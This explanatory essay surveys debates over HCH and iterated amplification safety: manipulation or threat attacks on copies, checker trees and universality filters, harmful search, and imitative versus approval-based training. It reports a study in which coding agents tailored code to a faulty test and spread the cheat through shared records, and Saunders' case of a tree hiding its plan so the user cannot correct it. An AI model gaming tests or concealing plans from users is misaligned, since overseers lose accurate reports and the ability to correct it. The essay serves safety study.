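In 2022, David Udell, then a philosophy PhD student, considered what could corrupt a researcher in the tree. Political ideologies show that words can persuade some people to abandon their goals for radically different ones. Udell was not very worried about these, since users can pick a careful H, warn H about the danger, and have H work in a serious frame of mind.

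Udell worried more about threats. Suppose a copy uses a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to check its work for unforeseen consequences. The program returns a valid proof that unless the copy meets certain demands, someone will simulate many instances of H and torture them forever. Even a calm and intelligent person who found no error in the proof might give in, though nobody has found such a proof.

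The last danger is a string of characters, perhaps nonsense, that changes its reader's goals the way flashing lights can set off a seizure. Human brains didn't evolve to be secure, so Udell thought such strings probably exist. Steiner doubted that copies would come across one unless something powerful was searching for it, and Udell agreed. If the tree doesn't run such searches itself, the main risk would then be strings that come in from outside.

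### Keeping attacks out

One of Udell's remedies is to limit the length of messages. A manifesto might convert a thoughtful researcher, but six common words probably wouldn't. Collman was less reassured, because the first message only has to lead its reader to ask a question that continues the conversion. Limiting each message therefore doesn't limit what a copy can read over a long exchange. Even six words allow 10²⁴ combinations if drawn freely from a 10,000-word vocabulary.

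Another remedy is to have a second set of copies review the first set's work and remove any copy that has gone wrong, which would roughly double the computation. But a checker who reads the attack is as vulnerable as the copy who read it first. Checkers might do better if they saw only a summary, or knew beforehand what to look for.

Udell would also have copies refuse dangerous topics, such as politics and decision theory (the study of how to make rational choices), by answering that they can't safely explore the question. This would make the tree less capable, but Udell considered the loss acceptable and thought a combination of such measures could solve the whole problem.

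Dai replied that Udell had overlooked adversaries outside the tree. A hostile AI could search for a message that looks innocent but leads a copy working on it to produce an attack, even though no copy had searched for one. Udell had assumed that no such adversary could reach the tree yet, so Udell's defense depends on when people use HCH and who can send it questions.

Dai also objected to the refusals because moral and social progress seem inescapably political. A tree that refuses political questions could speed up technology while leaving people to work out on their own how to use it wisely. Udell accepted this and hoped the tree would help build a second, more capable aligned AI that could handle politics later. Udell worried more about refusing questions about decision theory, because the remaining alignment work may require it and adversaries may confront people with such questions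 anyway.

A tree that won't discuss morality can still help with engineering, but it can't tell H what H would value after a lifetime of thought. This is a major limitation for a system meant to give a person's enlightened judgment.

Dai returned to these issues in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of AI risks that Dai had spent years trying to make clear to others. It includes problems with corrigibility and iterated amplification, as well as AI manipulating people, whether by accident or deliberately. When asked in the comments whether others had made progress, Dai wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems with iterated amplification and proposed solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work". Another commenter argued that if a problem has been around for years and nobody can explain how it would cause a catastrophe, it probably won't. That may be true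 of some problems on the list. An argument that corrupts every copy who reads it would clearly be dangerous, but it is uncertain whether a copy would ever encounter one.

### A cheat that spreads among coding agents

No one has tested an attack on a tree of people, but there is evidence of how bad behavior spreads among copies of a language model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task couldn't be finished. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

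Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and showed each agent the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Checking the work gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who saw it cheated too. This suggests that Udell's checkers would have to identify a corrupted copy's messages and also keep them from the other copies. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

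Shorter messages may have reduced cheating. In one experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen one. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated.

Copying a cheat is different from accepting an argument that changes one's values, and the cheat also showed agents how to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. People may also react quite differently from models. The models themselves differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If people differ as much in how they respond to attacks, the choice of H could matter as much as any rule about what the copies may read.

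## Harmful optimization arising among well-meaning copies

A tree can go wrong even if no copy makes a mistake and no message corrupts anyone. Well-meaning copies may together carry out a search for something none of them wants, because each sees only a small part of the search.

### Inventing a method that nobody understands

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky imagined copies who each live for one day, starting with only arithmetic and clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a tree of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing out the full table of them. These derivatives describe how the slope of the error changes, and for a network with a million adjustable numbers, the table would have a trillion entries. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains the method well enough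 for someone to use it. A person who has never learned calculus can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but that won't help them design a network.

Yudkowsky thought that if the tree invented the method anyway, its copies would be like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Like the person in the Chinese room, they would follow rules without understanding the method, so their goodness wouldn't affect the result. Letting them break the rules when something looked wrong wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the tree was using the method for good or evil.

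Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, but the copies in this plan have to be short-lived. The plan needs many examples of a person's work from start to finish, and nobody could collect enough of them if each took a month.

Christiano had compared his plan to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo searches ahead from a position, trains a network to predict the result of the search, and then uses the network to search further ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that a game of Go has a clear result, which keeps the program on target however little its parts understand. HCH can rely only on the copies' own opinions. Christiano didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each had little time.

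If Christiano is right that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, no copy needs to understand the whole tree to keep it safe, as long as none of them starts a harmful search. Whether the tree can do hard work without such a search is still disputed. Yudkowsky suspected that the copies would end up running something like a genetic algorithm, varying the candidates and keeping the ones they most approved of. He expected this search to find ways to manipulate the copies. Christiano thought a tree could avoid such a search even on tasks harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization.

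### Two innocent questions

Christiano saw two main ways for well-meaning copies to introduce harmful optimization. One is selection, in which copies pass some ideas on and drop others, so the tree favors ideas that spread. Christiano worried that enough selection could produce patterns that don't just persist, as Steiner's attractors do, but pursue goals of their own, much as evolution produced animals with goals. He thought reliability and security amplification could probably prevent this if people applied them to groups of copies as well as to single copies, though he found the problem "pretty complicated and confusing".

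The other way this can happen is that a copy splits a task into questions that look harmless. Suppose a copy has to decide what to do for a user. It asks, "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values, V. It then asks another copy, "What behavior is best according to V?" That copy looks for whatever scores highest on V, even though V is only a guess.

Saunders described how this could lead the tree to work against the user. If V leaves out something the user cares about, a user who learns of the plan will correct it, and the corrected plan will score lower on V, so the highest-scoring behavior may include hiding the plan. Saunders thought this might happen only if the copy answering the second question understood the user better than the copy who wrote V, and asked whether a milder search would be safe. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*,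 Christiano answered that the second question is never "robustly corrigible", even with a very good model of the user and very mild optimization.

He recommended asking instead, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is V, what should I do?" Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that you like apples and 40% sure that you like oranges. The right fruit is worth 10 points to you, the wrong fruit is worth nothing, and being asked a question subtracts 1 point. Asking first is worth 9 points and buying apples is worth 6 on average, but an assistant who treats V as settled buys apples without asking.

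Dai had assumed that V would include this uncertainty. Christiano replied that the copy also has to know that V is supposed to describe *the user's* values. A copy who knows only the weights of 60 and 40, and not whose tastes they describe, has no reason to think that the user could resolve the uncertainty.

The safer wording also lets the copy reject a plan for reasons outside V. If working backward from V leads to a step such as making sure the user can't interfere, the copy should notice that the step is bad. Christiano wanted the same care throughout the tree. A copy that wants to make the user toast should ask for the fastest way that leaves the user in control, or for a method together with its pros and cons, rather than just the fastest way. He expected this to require a larger tree for the same performance.

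Whether a question is safe depends partly on how the copy uses the answer. Christiano admitted that his original example was sloppy, because asking what is best according to V is a good way to *predict* which action the user would judge best. The question becomes dangerous when the copy uses the answer to decide what to do. Copies would have to keep track of this difference across millions of questions, often without knowing what the copy above will do with their answers.

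Christiano wrote that H would have to do more than be sensible, and that he didn't know exactly what a copy must do to stay corrigible. He could imagine a sufficiently paranoid person managing it already, but he expected success mainly because he thought researchers would work out which kinds of optimization cause trouble. If he is right, choosing a kind and careful H is not enough, and the tree's alignment depends on a theory that nobody had worked out when he wrote.

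### A tree that inspects itself

In January 2019, Christiano returned to the danger of selection, writing that selection among ideas in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people could be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. He hoped the copies' deliberate efforts would grow faster than this accidental optimization as the tree got larger, and he suggested using the tree to inspect its own work.

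Every answer would come with a record of the work behind it. A checking tree would look for the best argument that something is wrong with the record, then judge whether that argument justifies rejecting the record. It would do this three times, and if the majority verdict was to reject, the copy above would receive a blank symbol instead of the answer. The checking trees would filter their own work in the same way.

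This relies on a property that Christiano calls *universality*. A system is universal with respect to a class of programs if we would trust its beliefs over those of any program in the class. For example, if an AI writes a novel by copying from an obscure book, an ordinary reviewer may miss the copying, but a universal one knows whatever the AI knows, including the text's source. Similarly, a harmful process inside HCH that tries to take over the tree must in some sense "know" why its attempt could work. A universal checker would know this too and could reject the work.

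If failures are random, a majority vote among three checks can reduce the risk of harm. If a computation turns harmful with probability ε, and a check needs k times as many resources and so fails with probability kε, the chance that a majority of the checks fail is on the order of k²ε². With ε at one in a million and k at 100, that is about one in a hundred million. With k at 1,000, it is about one in a million, the same as ε, so the filter has no benefit. Voting works better here than it did for Christiano's trio because "Is there a problem?" has only two answers, so good voters can't split between many good proposals.

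Repeating a check doesn't help if a particular input makes every check fail, so these failures are harder to handle than random ones. Christiano hoped that only a small part of any computation could be harmful, so that a smaller tree, on which the harmful process couldn't run, could detect it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized the proposal, did not understand this step and wanted a concrete example of harmful optimization running "on top of" well-meaning people.

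The filter also relies on finding the best argument against a record, and a powerful search for convincing arguments may return one that is convincing for the wrong reasons. Shah raised this worry about universality in general, and believed that part of the intended remedy was to let people read only a small set of safe inputs. If so, the filter needs something like low-bandwidth overseers, and much of the copies' common sense is lost.

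### Imitation and approval

Hubinger made a more optimistic case in 2020, based on what happens if training succeeds perfectly. Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a score of how far its outputs are from the training target. A loss function L is *outer aligned at optimum* if every model M with L(M) = L*, where L* is the lowest loss any model can reach, is at least trying to do what we want. Hubinger included "trying" so that HCH would count as aligned even though it would still make honest mistakes.

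A commenter named Ofer objected that no loss function could pass this test, because for any perfect model there is another that gives the same answers but hacks the computer's operating system before it starts. Hubinger replied that he counted every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output, so the hack would make the two models' outputs different.

No real training run reaches a perfect score, but Hubinger thought the perfect case still mattered because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a poor guide when people optimize hard for it. If only aligned models can get the best possible score, optimizing harder doesn't lead toward a point where the measure fails, though a model can still go wrong before it reaches that score.

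Hubinger used this test to compare two versions of iterated amplification. In *imitative amplification*, engineers train a model M to match what a person H would answer when consulting M. If training succeeds perfectly, M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q, which is the definition of HCH. People can reason about the result because it is a tree of humans.

In *approval-based amplification*, engineers train the model to give answers that the person consulting it would approve of. The result is a tree in which people alternate with models trained to win approval, which is not the same as whatever answer HCH would like best. If a misleading answer can win more approval than an honest one, training rewards every model in the tree for giving it. The people could try to avoid this by writing their own answers first and rating only how close the model's answer comes. Hubinger doubted this would work,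 because reading the model's answer could change how they think about the rating.

This is a good argument for preferring imitation, but it doesn't show that HCH is aligned. Hubinger's argument for alignment relied on HCH being "just a bunch of humans". He thought there was a strong case that the group would be aligned if the humans' instructions forbade things like running arbitrary Turing machines (that is, arbitrary computer programs). A commenter pointed out that human society is also a group of humans and often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

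Later that year, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, made the claim more cautiously, saying that HCH's alignment depends heavily on who the people are and what policy they follow. Users control what those people do, and Hubinger hoped to use that control to ensure that all the optimization comes from the people and not from selection among ideas. He accepted that the people might still carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose. But controlling each person's instructions doesn't by itself control which ideas spread among them, so fulfilling this hope requires something like Christiano's filter.

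### Bans on programs and searches

A ban on unknown programs is meant to prevent Yudkowsky's scenario, where the copies run software whose purpose they can't see. How much the ban limits what the tree can do depends on how much each copy may read. Dai pointed out that low-bandwidth overseers may be unable to do anything complicated without running arbitrary programs, since each copy contributes so little. Hubinger agreed that such overseers probably couldn't do much and said that HCH needs copies who read longer messages. But longer messages leave room for the attacks that short ones were meant to prevent, so the ban makes it harder to defend the tree against manipulation.

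Saunders also thought the ban was too narrow. Copies could avoid unknown programs and still search through huge numbers of texts for the one that other copies approve of most. Without a rule against this, Saunders argued, imitative amplification belongs in the same class as approval-based amplification. Even a model that imitated people perfectly would be imitating people who run the approval search themselves.

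The more candidate texts the copies compare, the more likely they are to choose one they have misjudged, even if every copy rates the texts honestly. Suppose that one candidate in a million is so persuasive that copies rate it above every honest answer. If they compare ten candidates, the chance that such a text is among them is about one in 100,000. If they compare a billion, about a thousand such texts will be among them, and the copies will choose one of these.

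The copies could avoid doing this, but Saunders worried that many problems can't be solved any other way. One example is finding better ways to split up questions than people already know. If H has no method for inventing them, the obvious approach is to try many and keep those that seem to work best. Saunders expected that defining rules that were safe but still left the system highly capable could take a lot more alignment work.

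Saunders also thought approval could be made safer than Hubinger suggested. Automatic checks could reject any answer outside a defined safe class, and a skeptical judge could reject any answer they didn't understand. Saunders still preferred imitation where people know how to split a problem without searching, and would use approval only for the rest. That seems more practical than choosing one method for everything, but the hardest problems, where safety matters most, will probably need approval.

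### Safe at what level of ability?

Hubinger replied to Dai that if the ban makes HCH too weak, the problem is competitiveness, not alignment. A *competitive* system is about as capable and cheap as the unsafe systems that others could build. Dai answered that alignment becomes trivial if no level of ability is required. For example, users could tell the copies to answer only simple arithmetic questions, and the tree would be perfectly safe. So it means little to claim that HCH is aligned without specifying how capable the tree has to be.

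Hubinger accepted this point and restated his claim. He said that a tree of actual people given careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned. He preferred to talk about HCH for a specific H, because nobody knows what strange instructions a given level of ability would require.

Dai's objection still has force, because the danger comes from those strange instructions. A tree that does arithmetic doesn't need to run unknown programs or search for approved answers, but a tree that designs a powerful AI might. Evidence that the first tree is safe is therefore weak evidence that the second is. In his own overview, Hubinger asks for proposals that are both aligned and competitive, and rejects doing nothing even though it is safe. By that standard, someone defending HCH should specify the people, their instructions and the tasks, and then argue that the resulting tree would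 be both safe and capable.

Hubinger had reasons to think imitation could compete. Imitation is a language-modeling problem, so it benefits from general progress on language models. And the most important use of a first advanced AI may be designing a better one, which needs reasoning more than fine motor control. But if important work requires flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce, HCH won't be able to do it.

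They also disagreed about how much computational overhead would be acceptable in a safe system. Hubinger thought a constant factor would probably be fine, even in a race against less careful developers. Christiano had told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". He was referring to the AI system that people would actually use, not the imaginary tree. A careful tree can be enormous if training can compress its work into a fast model.

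According to Dai, that compression is one reason Christiano and the research organization Ought moved from imitation toward approval. Once a person with many assistants can do more than the model can learn, the closest imitation may be a bad one. For example, a model that can't follow a proof might reproduce most of its sentences but get the crucial step wrong. Training on approval could instead reward a simpler answer that works. Dai suggested that the person could deliberately give simpler answers, as a teacher does for a child, and simplify them further whenever the model stopped learning. This would keep imitation workable, but the model would learn from a weaker tree.

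### Answers that make themselves come true

In a later discussion with Yudkowsky, Hubinger still thought that amplifying a trusted person directly, without imitation, was "very likely to be safe and superhuman", though probably not fully competitive. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently complicated arrangements would break even a faithfully simulated person, but he expected HCH schemes to fail long before that point because real imitations are imperfect.

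*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, describes a problem that bears on the claim that we know what perfect imitation leads to. If people act on a model's predictions, the model may be able to choose self-fulfilling ones. For instance, a prediction that the stock market will fall could cause the fall by leading people to sell. Optimizing only for accuracy favors predictions whose results are stable and easy to foresee, whether or not those results are good for anyone.

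In imitative amplification, the model predicts what H will write after reading the model's own answers. If the chains of questions never end, a model that always gave Slepnev's brainwashing "universal answer" would predict H correctly every time. A model could therefore score perfectly without implementing the tree that Hubinger had in mind. In his 2020 overview, Hubinger mentioned a milder problem, in which a model gives simpler and less useful answers because they make H easier to predict.

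Christiano's training loop offers some protection because each new model learns from a person who consults the *previous* model, so the new model's answers can't change what it is trying to predict. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a model predicting a similar model may expect both to give nearly the same output. It could then choose an answer that would come true if both gave it, even though neither can influence the other.
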